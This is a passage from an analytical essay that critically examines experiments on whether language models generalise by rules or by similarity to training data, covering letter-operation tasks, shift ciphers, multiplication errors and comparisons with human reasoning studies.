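The verdict quoted earlier, that language models are "not principled reasoners", comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues. They trained their own networks, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, on an artificial task with letters, so they knew exactly what data the networks had seen.

The task uses two operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. A position shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each question gives a string and two operations to apply in order. The network writes the intermediate string and the remaining operation, then the answer. For APPL with a rotation and then a shift, it should write NCCY and the remaining shift, then answer CCYN.

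Zhao and colleagues compared four conditions.

| Condition | What is new in the test | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Nothing about the operations | 100% | 0 |
| Composition | The sequence, though both operations are familiar | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly out-of-distribution | One of the two operations | 0.00% | 0.17 |
| Out-of-distribution | Every operation | 0.00% | 0.30 |

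Exact match is the share of outputs with every symbol right. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to repair an output, here scaled so that 0 is perfect. Exact match drops sharply at the first change and stays low, while edit distance worsens gradually on the same outputs, so reading only one column of the table would give the wrong idea of how suddenly these networks fail. In one example, a network had to rotate HUSP twice, which gives HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, then shifted that string instead of rotating it, and answered HFCU. This output scores nothing on exact match but gets credit on edit distance for the correct first step.

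The order of the rows is also a choice. Zhao and colleagues rank the conditions by counting what is new in each. But their main theorem measures distance by total variation, which puts the three changed conditions equally far from the training data. The total variation is 1 for each because none of the test questions in these conditions could have occurred in training.

### What the theorem leaves open

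Zhao and colleagues present their theorem as the foundation for the view that distance from the training data governs success. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × TV + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Loss is an error score from 0 to B, TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and n is the number of training examples.

This upper limit allows the error to grow with distance but does not imply that it will. A program that carries out both operations exactly has a test loss of 0 in every condition, and it satisfies the inequality just as the networks do. The limit stops constraining the loss once TV reaches one half, because 2B × ½ is B, the largest loss possible. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and B. Without it, the limit constrains nothing only when TV reaches 1, but TV is 1 in all three changed conditions.

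The proof has a gap too. The formula's last term comes from an inequality that applies to a model chosen before the training examples are drawn, but a trained network depends on those examples. For example, a pupil who memorises a million 30-digit sums has zero training loss. If new sums come from the same distribution, TV is 0 and the formula gives a test loss close to zero, but the pupil would fail on practically every new sum. An appendix adds a theorem that success declines exponentially with the number of novelties in a task, but its proof assumes that each novelty multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1.

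So the case for pattern matching rests on the experiments.

### The informative condition

In the out-of-distribution condition, the operation in the test never occurred in training. No learner could have known what its label meant, so the score of zero is not evidence either way about whether the network learned rules. The partly out-of-distribution condition, as defined, has the same flaw. The HUSP example, which Zhao and colleagues place under that condition, is slightly different because the network had seen rotation, though only followed by a shift. But if every training question lists the same two operations, a network can answer them all correctly without reading the list.

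That would also explain their most striking result. Networks that had seen only a rotation followed by a shift, and then had to do the shift first, got every final answer right and every intermediate string wrong. The two operations commute, meaning that either order gives the same final string, so a network that ignored the requested order and rotated first, as in training, would get the same scores. Zhao and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign of pattern matching, but the test contained no new function by the definition of Pruthi and colleagues.

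The composition condition is the informative one. The networks had seen a rotation then a shift, a shift then a rotation, and two shifts, and they had to perform two rotations. A learner with the rule "do each listed operation in turn" could do this. The networks got the first step right every time and then almost always gave the wrong answer. Even the 0.01% of answers that were correct look accidental. If a network always shifts after a rotation, it will be right only for strings like ANAN, where a shift and a rotation give the same result. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, have this property.

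This is good evidence that these networks did not have the general rule. It is weaker evidence that they relied on similarity to stored cases, because "after a rotation, always shift" is itself a rule that fits the training data perfectly. The training also had very little variety. Two operations make only four sequences, and the networks were trained on three of them. Because the operations commute, those three amount to two functions.

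Zhao and colleagues also tried a third operation, reversing the string, which does not commute with the shift. Exact match on a new combination rose to 7% for two shifts and 9% for two reversals. On the two-reversal test, a model that followed every reversal with a shift would be right by chance on one four-letter string in 26, or 3.8%, so chance alone does not explain the 9%. When they fine-tuned two existing language models on the original operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% in the composition condition and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%.

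Other changes lowered accuracy just as much. Networks trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter string exactly right, and often produced four letters anyway. Accuracy also fell from 100% to zero when the strings put familiar letters in an unfamiliar order. This last result is harder to explain by unread labels, and is closer to what a similarity-based mechanism would produce.

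### A little new data, and the replies

When Zhao and colleagues continued training the networks with examples of the unseen operations mixed in, about 0.015% of the data was enough for the networks to begin handling them well. The researchers call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. Chengshuai Zhao told VentureBeat that relying on it "risks creating a cycle of constant patching" as new cases turn up.

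Fast recovery can also be evidence against pattern matching. A lookup table would improve only on the added examples. A network that improves on thousands of other strings has used the examples to learn an operation, or to select the intended one of two rules. When the strings are new but the operations are not, the evidence favours Zhao and colleagues. Extra training helped quickly when the added strings were close to the test strings, but accuracy stayed near its floor once the added strings were three edits away from the test strings.

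Sean Goedecke objected on his blog that a toy example cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Zhao and colleagues concede that their letters may not capture the richness of natural language, and that hidden training data limit how precisely anyone can check their view on commercial models. They take the similar failures of the two fine-tuned models as evidence that the result carries over. But those models were trained just as narrowly and failed on the same letter task, so the comparison shows that size and earlier training did not help much on that task. It doesn't show how models behave after broader training.

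Later experiments have varied the training, with very different results. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-4B, on five operations on strings of symbols. In each experiment, they left one operation out of the multi-step examples, so the model saw it only by itself during fine-tuning, and then tested the model on chains that used it. Depending on the operation, the model solved between 93.6% and 99.5% of the three-step chains and between 66.7% and 87.1% of the nine-step chains, although no training chain had more than five steps. Even after fine-tuning on single steps alone, it solved 91.8% of three-step chains. The lower scores on long chains may only reflect small errors that accumulate from step to step.

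*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes an even cleaner case, in which a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps solved every test problem, including problems of up to eleven steps. By contrast, *COGITAO* (2025) reports that leading vision models "still consistently fail" when they have to combine familiar changes to an image in a new way. For one pair of changes, *COGITAO* kept both orders out of training so that models could not learn from an equivalent sequence.

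Pruthi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for the composition condition, because they also trained small networks from scratch and their random letter substitutions are the same kind of operation as a rotation. Their networks that wrote out every intermediate string were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length. They trained on about 29 of the 36 possible pairs of six substitutions, while the networks of Zhao and colleagues trained on three of four pairs. Since both studies withheld about the same share, the most likely reason for the opposite results is the variety of the training examples. Training on many different pairs makes it hard for a network to succeed with a shortcut such as always shifting after a rotation. The studies differ in other ways too, so a firm answer would require adding operations to the task of Zhao and colleagues one at a time.

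## What shape of decline each mechanism predicts

Premise 1 predicts a flat accuracy curve for a system that has the rule, and premise 2 predicts a falling one for a system that relies on similarity. Only a system that applies the rule without error is certain to produce a flat curve. A system that applies the right rule but makes occasional errors is less accurate on long problems than on short ones, and its curve can be almost identical to that of a similarity-based system.

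### Two mechanisms with the same curve

Take the similarity model described earlier, in which similarity is exp(−distance) and the chance of an answer is its share of the total similarity. Let one stored case have the right answer, at distance d from the question, and let all the stored cases with wrong answers have a combined similarity of 0.1 to any question. Then

accuracy = exp(−d) / (exp(−d) + 0.1)

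Suppose a system has the right rule and carries out each step correctly 97% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the system's accuracy on a problem with n steps is 0.97ⁿ.

| Distance from the stored case | Accuracy of the similarity-based system | Steps the problem needs | Accuracy of the noisy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 3 | 91% |
| 1 | 79% | 8 | 78% |
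| 2 | 58% | 18 | 58% |
| 3 | 33% | 36 | 33% |

With a hundred test items at each distance, chance alone would move these scores by three to five points, so nobody could tell the two systems apart.

The step counts in the table are calculated to make the noisy rule match the similarity-based system. At distance d, this requires n = ln(1 + 0.1eᵈ) / 0.0305 steps, where 0.0305 is −ln 0.97. Some set of step counts will reproduce any falling curve, so a researcher who infers the number of steps from the errors can always defend the rule, just as one who defines distance by the errors can always find a decline.

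Tests can distinguish the hypotheses only if they measure the number of steps separately from distance. If the problems at all four distances need ten steps each, the noisy rule should give 74% accuracy at every distance, and a decline would be evidence against it. If the number of steps grows while distance stays the same, the similarity-based system should have the flat curve. Tests on longer and longer sums can't distinguish the hypotheses, because distance and the number of steps increase together. A 30-digit sum is three times as long as the longest sum in training and also needs three times as many column additions.

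The other mechanisms can produce falling curves too. A lookup table that holds every two-digit sum, half of the three-digit sums and a tenth of the four-digit sums scores 100%, 50% and 10%, although none of its answers is partly right. A patchwork of heuristics does well on the inputs its heuristics cover, so its curve depends on where that coverage ends.

The steepness of the decline does not identify the mechanism either. In the similarity formula, accuracy falls gradually when the stored cases with wrong answers have a combined similarity of 0.1. If their combined similarity is only one in a million, accuracy stays above 97% up to distance 10 and is below 2% by distance 18. The system uses the same similarity matching at every distance, even though its accuracy on a graph looks like competence followed by collapse.

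Researchers nevertheless interpret these shapes, sometimes in different ways. Zhao and colleagues connect pattern matching with a steady exponential decline as a task becomes more novel. Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" study emphasized a sudden collapse. In the cipher experiments described below, the researchers treat a gradual decline as characteristic of genuine but noisy reasoning. All three interpretations could be right for their own tasks, but the shape alone doesn't establish any of them.

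### Averages, scores and limits

Psychologists faced a similar problem with learning curves. William Estes warned in 1956 that a smooth curve averaged over a group does not show that any member learned gradually. Gallistel and colleagues found in 2004 that the average curves in conditioning experiments rose smoothly while most individual animals changed abruptly.

The same can happen with accuracy curves. Imagine five networks that add perfectly up to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 digits and always fail on anything longer. Their average accuracy declines steadily, from 80% on six-digit sums to 60% on ten-digit sums and 40% on fourteen-digit sums, even though each network's accuracy drops from 100% to zero as soon as the sums exceed its limit.

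Averaging over items has the same effect within a single network. A score of 60% might mean that the network gets each item right six times in ten, or that it always gets 60% of the items right and always fails on the rest. Running each item several times would tell these cases apart if the network's output varies between runs, but many studies run each item only once, with the randomness turned off.

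Lenient scoring can also make an abrupt failure look gradual. A network that computes only the last ten digits of a sum gets every answer of up to ten digits right and every longer answer wrong. But a score that gives credit for each correct digit falls gradually, to 67% on fifteen-digit answers, 50% on twenty-digit answers and 33% on thirty-digit answers.

Strict scoring can make a small decline in accuracy look like a collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden gains in ability, as language models grow, come from scores that give no partial credit. If a network gets each letter of a 50-letter sentence right with a probability of 99%, 95% or 90%, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole sentence right 61%, 8% or 0.5% of the time.

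Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to encode and decode messages by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When it had to reply with the result only, it got 64% of the English messages exactly right with a shift of 3, 11% with a shift of 6 and 4% with a shift of 9. The character error rate, roughly the share of characters that need correcting, was 12%, 44% and 56% for the same shifts. With a shift of 6, GPT-4o still got more than half the characters right, although judged by exact matches alone it could hardly do the task.

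A system that has learned the rule can also fail abruptly if it runs out of memory or space to write. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products. At ten tokens per product, a network with a limit of 4,000 tokens has just enough room. Two 21-digit numbers take 441 products, or 4,410 tokens, so the network can't finish. Its accuracy could drop from 100% to zero when the numbers get one digit longer, even though its method hasn't changed.

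### Matched fragments or accumulating errors

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to tell pattern matching from accumulating error, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, one fragment of the graph is 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Their first hypothesis was that transformers match such fragments to fragments in their training data and string them together. Their second was that errors accumulate over a long calculation.

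"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering nearly all those up to a certain size. The model became almost perfect on new problems within that range but failed on larger ones. Training it on written working did not help with the larger problems, and neither did continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one version.

This drop is much too steep to come from random slips at a constant rate. The largest problems in the training range needed nine single-digit products. If GPT-3 solved 99% of those problems, and the number of steps is proportional to the number of products, the same error rate per step would still give 97% accuracy on problems with 25 products. Something else must have gone wrong on the larger problems. GPT-3 may have been matching fragments, or it may never have learned to write out an answer that long.

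Dziri and colleagues provide more direct evidence by looking up the fragments of each calculation in the training data. They found fragments from correctly answered problems much more often than fragments from incorrectly answered ones. They take this high correlation as a sign of pattern matching, but it would also appear if the network had a rule and carried out familiar steps more reliably, as a person might with 5 × 5 compared with 7 × 8.

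They also classified the errors in the written working. A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct operation on inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which Dziri and colleagues interpret as a failure to compose steps into a correct whole. I think this gets the evidence backwards.<br>

A propagation error is by definition a step that the network carried out correctly on wrong inputs. In a chain of 18 steps with a 3% chance of error at each, a system that has the rule would make about nine propagation errors for every local error.

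The study's best evidence for memorisation is a third type of error, the restoration error, in which a correct result follows from an incorrect calculation. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the working. Someone who relied on that working would rarely reach the right answer after a mistake.

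*Faith and Fate* also proves limits on accuracy as errors accumulate. If a task needs n independent applications of an operation, and each fails with probability ε, the chance of a correct answer is at most about (1 − ε)ⁿ, apart from answers that are right by luck. (The paper says that the probability of error "decreases" as n grows, but under its formula the probability rises towards 1.) When each step depends on the last, a system may also return by chance from a wrong intermediate result to the right one. If the probability of this is at most c at each step, long-run accuracy is at most c/(c + ε), which is 25% when c is 1% and ε is 3%.

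The proofs apply to any solver that makes such errors, including a person working by hand, so their conclusions aren't specific to transformers or pattern matching. They also assume that the solver doesn't check its work. A solver that slips on 3% of steps gets a 36-step problem right only 33% of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten slips, that rises to 90%.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed the noise explanation further and presented it as an alternative to the conclusion of Dziri and colleagues. They proposed that small errors build up in a transformer's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier tokens, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. From this they derived a formula relating accuracy to task complexity, with two adjustable numbers (a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens). The formula closely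 matched the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though not in every case.

The agreement makes noise a serious explanation for errors on long, repetitive tasks. But the similarity formula also has two adjustable numbers, the background and the rate at which similarity falls, so a good fit by the noise formula doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation. Raju and Netrapalli also used their analysis to write prompts that reduced the error rate, which is stronger evidence for noise than the fit.

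### A task that separates frequency from difficulty

Musawi and Lu used a shift cipher. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. The rotation in Zhao and colleagues' experiments is a shift of 13.

A shift cipher is useful here because the most common shift on the web is also among the hardest to work out by counting. That shift is 13, which forum members use to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials, the latter because Julius Caesar used it. The other 22 shifts are rare. A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common in web text as a shift of 12, but it takes only one more step per letter to decode by counting along the alphabet.

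A solver who only moves backwards through the alphabet needs 25 steps per letter for a shift of 25. But the alphabet wraps round, so moving forwards one step gives the same letter, and a solver who takes the shorter direction finds a shift of 13 hardest. The table shows the accuracy each mechanism predicts for a seven-letter word if every step succeeds 99% of the time.

| Mechanism | Shift 1 | Shift 6 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 |
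|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy counting, backwards only | 93% | 66% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Noisy counting, shorter direction | 93% | 66% | 43% | 40% | 93% |
| Memorisation | High | Low | Low | High | Low |

Memorisation predicts a peak at 13, counting in the shorter direction predicts a trough there, and counting only backwards predicts a steady decline.

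McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*, using a hundred ordinary sentences from a news site. They told the models the shift, gave an example and asked for the decoded sentence without any intermediate steps. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with every other shift.

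These are the three peaks that memorisation predicts. Counting cannot explain why GPT-4 scored 2% with a shift of 2, between two shifts that it handled well. Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores either. GPT-4's answers needed an average of 3.4 single-character changes to match the correct sentence with a shift of 13, compared with 68.4 with a shift of 10. For one message with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

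The probability of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the result. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way language models learn. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

A network that has learned a cipher imperfectly gives several answers some chance of fitting the message, which gives more probable answers an advantage. Probability shouldn't matter here, because only one answer actually fits. Suppose the letters fit "owl" 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable in the sentence. The network will then rate "own" 50 times as likely as "owl". GPT-4 made this mistake, turning "building a bridge of their owl" into "building a bridge of their own".

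This kind of error means that GPT-4 did not apply the cipher exactly, but the model may still have a rule. A person who decodes a smudged message by the right method may also correct an unlikely word to a likely one. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some of these tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them, and they expected step-by-step prompting to raise the scores.

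### Counting, memory and probability together

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 a similar task, but had them write out the decoding letter by letter. They used seven-letter strings, from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and tested all 25 shifts.

GPT-4's average accuracy was 32%, and its curve combined features that different mechanisms predict. Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, as expected if the model counts in the shorter direction and sometimes makes mistakes. But the curve also had a peak at 13, where counting predicts the lowest accuracy. The other two models showed similar trends.

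The strongest evidence for counting is in the individual letters. With a shift of 23, X stands for A, and a solver can decode it by counting back 23 places or forward 3. A solver that counts 3 places in the wrong direction gets U. With shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters clustered where this mistake would put them. Neither stored answers nor a preference for probable words obviously explains that pattern.

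For each shift and type of string, Prabhakar and colleagues sorted 100 cases by whether all the written letters were right and whether the final answer was right.

| Type of string and shift | All written letters right | Final answer right | Final answer right despite a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, shift 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Common, shift 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense, shift 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
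| Nonsense, shift 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

With a shift of 13, the letters GPT-4 wrote in its working were no more accurate than with a shift of 4, and perhaps slightly less, but it gave many more correct answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also get from the coded word to the answer using memory, which could correct faulty working. The probability of the string explains much of the rest. GPT-4 often corrected its working when the answer was a common word, and sometimes ignored correct working when the answer was nonsense.

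Even the letters GPT-4 wrote don't fit simple counting. With a shift of 4, 26% of the common words had every letter right. At a constant error rate per place, only about 1% would be fully right with a shift of 13, but 16% were. Memory may have helped with the individual letters too, or GPT-4 may not have moved one place at a time. The steps for each letter happen inside the network, so Prabhakar and colleagues had to assume how many there were.

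Prabhakar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to GPT-4's answers and found that answer probability, the frequency of the shift on the web, and the number of places moved in the shorter direction around the alphabet each had a highly significant effect. But the evidence for a separate effect of frequency depends heavily on the shift of 13, because the other common shifts, 1 and 3, are also easy. And because they ran each word only once, the declining curve could partly reflect a growing number of words that GPT-4 would always get wrong.

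In another variation of the task, numbers replaced the letters and GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic. Giving it each letter's position in the alphabet raised its scores on the original task, but they still peaked at a shift of 13. When it had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, working step by step no longer helped, so it evidently needed the written letters even though its final answers often differed from them.

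Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined memorisation with a probabilistic, noisy form of reasoning. That seems right for this task. The evidence supports parts of both explanations, so neither "pattern matching" nor "the rule" fully describes what GPT-4 did.

### Newer models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it did much better on ciphers than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on probability, ranging from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. It did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on the most probable sentences, but better with 13 on less probable ones.

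In its hidden working, o1 used far more tokens for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, even where its accuracy was almost the same. Counting would have needed slightly fewer steps for 12, so the extra tokens suggest an effect of frequency. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while token use rises, particularly when scores are close to 100%.

Musawi and Lu's GPT-4o results suggest that familiarity with a shift helps mainly when the text is familiar too. When GPT-4o could write out its working, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of English texts with shifts of 3, 6 and 9. On random letters it scored 28%, 40% and 32%, with no advantage for the common shift of 3. Each score comes from only 25 texts, so the differences among the random-letter scores mean little.

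Reasoning models have since become much more accurate. *CipherBank* (2025) reports 88% for DeepSeek-R1 with a shift of 13, compared with 42% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) used Prabhakar and colleagues' common strings with all 25 shifts. GPT-4o averaged 80% with a simple prompt, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 94% at its lowest effort setting and 98% at its highest. With 25 strings per shift, o3-mini's highest score amounts to 10 errors in 625, which leaves little room for the large peaks and troughs seen in GPT-4.

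With a different prompt, which asked the model to choose a strategy before solving each problem, o3-mini's score fell from 72% at low effort to 31% at medium and 25% at high. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, so it doesn't show that the model got worse at ciphers the longer it worked.

Chen and colleagues' simple-prompt results are good evidence that a model can now decode common words with rare shifts almost as reliably as an exact rule would. But the study used only the most probable strings, and o1 had done worst on the least probable ones, so the results don't show whether answer probability still affects performance.

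## How human accuracy changes as cases become unfamiliar

Premise 4 is that people, unlike networks, do not become less accurate as cases become less familiar. The evidence so far is mixed. People did well on simple letter puzzles that used an unfamiliar alphabet, but they made many mistakes about whether a painting is still to the north after someone turns around. Much of the confidence in the premise comes from a famous argument about how human thought must work rather than from measurements.

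### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this argument in 1988, against the view that neural networks are good models of the mind. It starts from an ability they called systematicity: people who can think one thought can also think others made of the same parts. In outline:

1. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs".
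2. A mind that builds thoughts out of symbols, and processes them according to their arrangement, has this ability automatically, because both thoughts use the same three symbols in the same kind of arrangement.
3. A neural network may have the ability or lack it. Nothing prevents someone from building one that handles the first sentence and fails on the second.
4. Human thought is systematic throughout, so the ability can't be an accident.

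Therefore the mind works on symbols, and a network can explain thought only if it implements a symbol system.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies, that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed and that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed. Step 2 also has a problem. A mind that works on symbols could have a rule that allows only dogs as the subject of "chase", and it would then understand only one of the two sentences. General rules therefore explain systematicity, and symbols alone do not guarantee that the rules are general.

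Even if the systematicity argument succeeds, it shows only that people have an ability. It does not establish premise 4, which is about how often they get the right answer. Someone who can understand both sentences may still misread the less expected one more often. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, point out that the classic work described what people can do mainly through thought experiments.

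### Extending a pattern beyond the examples

In 1997 the psychologists Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel measured how people extrapolate. Participants learned to predict the length of a second bar from the length of a horizontal bar they were shown. The relationship between the two lengths was linear, exponential or quadratic, depending on the participant. The test included first bars with lengths outside the training range.

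Suppose the training bars are between 30 and 70 units long and the right response is always twice the length. For a bar of 90 units, averaging the responses to similar bars would give at most 140, but the right response is 180. People's answers went well beyond the responses they had learned and had roughly the right shape, so people were not just averaging. But their answers deviated systematically from the true function, and people differed a good deal from one another, especially on the quadratic function.

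The model that best fitted the results, called EXAM, combines similarity with a rule. It retrieves the stored cases closest to the new one and extends a straight line through them. If bars of length 65 and 70 are stored with responses of 130 and 140, the line rises by 2 for each unit of length, so the model predicts 140 + 2 × 20 = 180 for a bar of 90. On a curve, this method becomes less accurate as the new case gets farther from the stored ones. If the right response is the length squared, divided by 50, the line through the cases at 65 and 70 gives 152 for a bar of 90, where the right response is 162. For a bar of 110, it gives 206 instead of 242.

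People therefore passed a test that simple averaging would fail, but even the mechanism that best described them would not stay equally accurate as cases became less familiar.

### Logic with unfamiliar content

Psychologists have known for decades that people's accuracy in judging whether an argument is valid depends on what the argument is about. Someone who applies a logical rule to variables should do equally well on any topic, because validity depends only on an argument's form. Yet many people judge this invalid argument to be valid: all students read, some people who read also write essays, therefore some students write essays. Far fewer accept another invalid argument with the same form: all students read, some people who read are professors, therefore some students are professors.

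Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with five language models on three kinds of logic problem. They gave 625 people new problems, written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On the easiest kind, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models were highly accurate, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models did better when the logically correct answer agreed with common beliefs.

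The third kind was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

Everyone in this study had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic but stayed close to chance when it was arbitrary, such as a rule that a card with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Another 360 people did no better when offered a 50p bonus for a correct answer. Lampinen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which academic mathematicians solved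 fewer than half of the arbitrary problems.

The card results directly contradict premise 4, because accuracy falls when the rule's content is unfamiliar, even though its form stays the same. In the results on arguments, accuracy depends on whether logic and belief agree. When an argument is invalid, a familiar, believable conclusion leads people to make more mistakes than a strange one does. The argument results therefore show that people's reasoning depends on content, but not that accuracy declines as cases get further from familiar ones.

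People who solve the drinking problem may never use the logical rule, and may instead rely on what they know about catching lawbreakers. They would then lack the general rule in both versions, which would count even more strongly against premise 4.

### Learning invented instructions

People look better when they have to learn a small language from a few examples, a task networks used to do especially badly. The best-known test for networks is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). In SCAN, a network learns to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. As *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises the results, the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of all commands. They did very badly when the test needed longer action sequences than those in training, or combined a word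 with others after the network had seen it only by itself.

Lake and Baroni contrasted this with a person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", and can immediately use it in any number of sentences. A follow-up by the same group, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), found that networks generalised a good deal in some new cases but did not learn the rules for combining words. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

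The person who learns "daxy" was another thought experiment, so Lake and Baroni went on to test real people. An early study with Tal Linzen, *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), found that people can learn invented function words from very few examples and apply them to new inputs. For the 2023 study, Lake and Baroni taught 25 people a language of seven words from 14 examples. Four of the words stood for colours, including "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. The others were functions:

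- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green.

People produced exactly the right sequence for 80.7% of the new instructions, and for 72.5% of those whose answer was longer than any in the examples. Guessing would be right less than 3% of the time even for a two-colour answer of known length, so people clearly can combine new functions after seeing only a few examples. But the conditions were favourable, because the examples stayed on the screen and Lake and Baroni excluded five of the original 30 participants for failing attention checks, as well as answers from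 people who had not mastered the relevant examples. About a quarter of the errors gave one colour for each word, as if "fep" named a colour too.

Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on 100,000 practice tasks, each with its own invented grammar. This is called meta-learning because the network practises learning from examples instead of learning one fixed language. During the test, its weights stayed fixed, so it had to infer what the new words meant from the examples in its input. The table compares people with the most systematic of ten trained networks.

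| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right on longer answers | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors with one colour per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate, so the close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The network got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer each time, which is a better sign of what it had learned.

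The same method also greatly reduced errors on one SCAN test. After ordinary training in which it saw "jump" only by itself, a transformer failed on 99.27% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. With meta-learning, a transformer failed on 0.22%. Both were standard transformers, so the original failure did not show that such networks are incapable of the task. However, the network trained by meta-learning failed on every command that needed a longer action sequence.

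Lake and Baroni explain that meta-learning works when the new task resembles the practice tasks, even if its items differ from the examples. This complicates the comparison with people, whose "training distribution" is no better known than that of a commercial language model. An instruction such as "wif blicket dax" is very different from anything a participant has read, but since childhood everyone has practised working out what a new word does from a few uses.

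### Nested sentences and rare words

Two recent studies tested people and language models on the same sentences, which became steadily harder or stranger. The results of both are easy to over-interpret.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested people and models on sentences with nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has a depth of one, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has a depth of two. As the depth rose from one to six, the accuracy of three models without a reasoning mode fell steadily from about 80% to between 24% and 52%. People's accuracy on plausible sentences was 83% at depth one, 67% at depth two, 39% at depth three and 72% at depth four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies when meaning and structure conflict.

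The recovery in human accuracy at depth four probably reflects the small sample. Each score comes from three volunteers who each answered six questions about a single sentence. The four percentages amount to 15, 12, 7 and 13 correct answers out of 18, so the recovery is a difference of six answers. Even if the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. They were not independent, because each person gave six, and the one sentence used at depth three may have been unusually hard.

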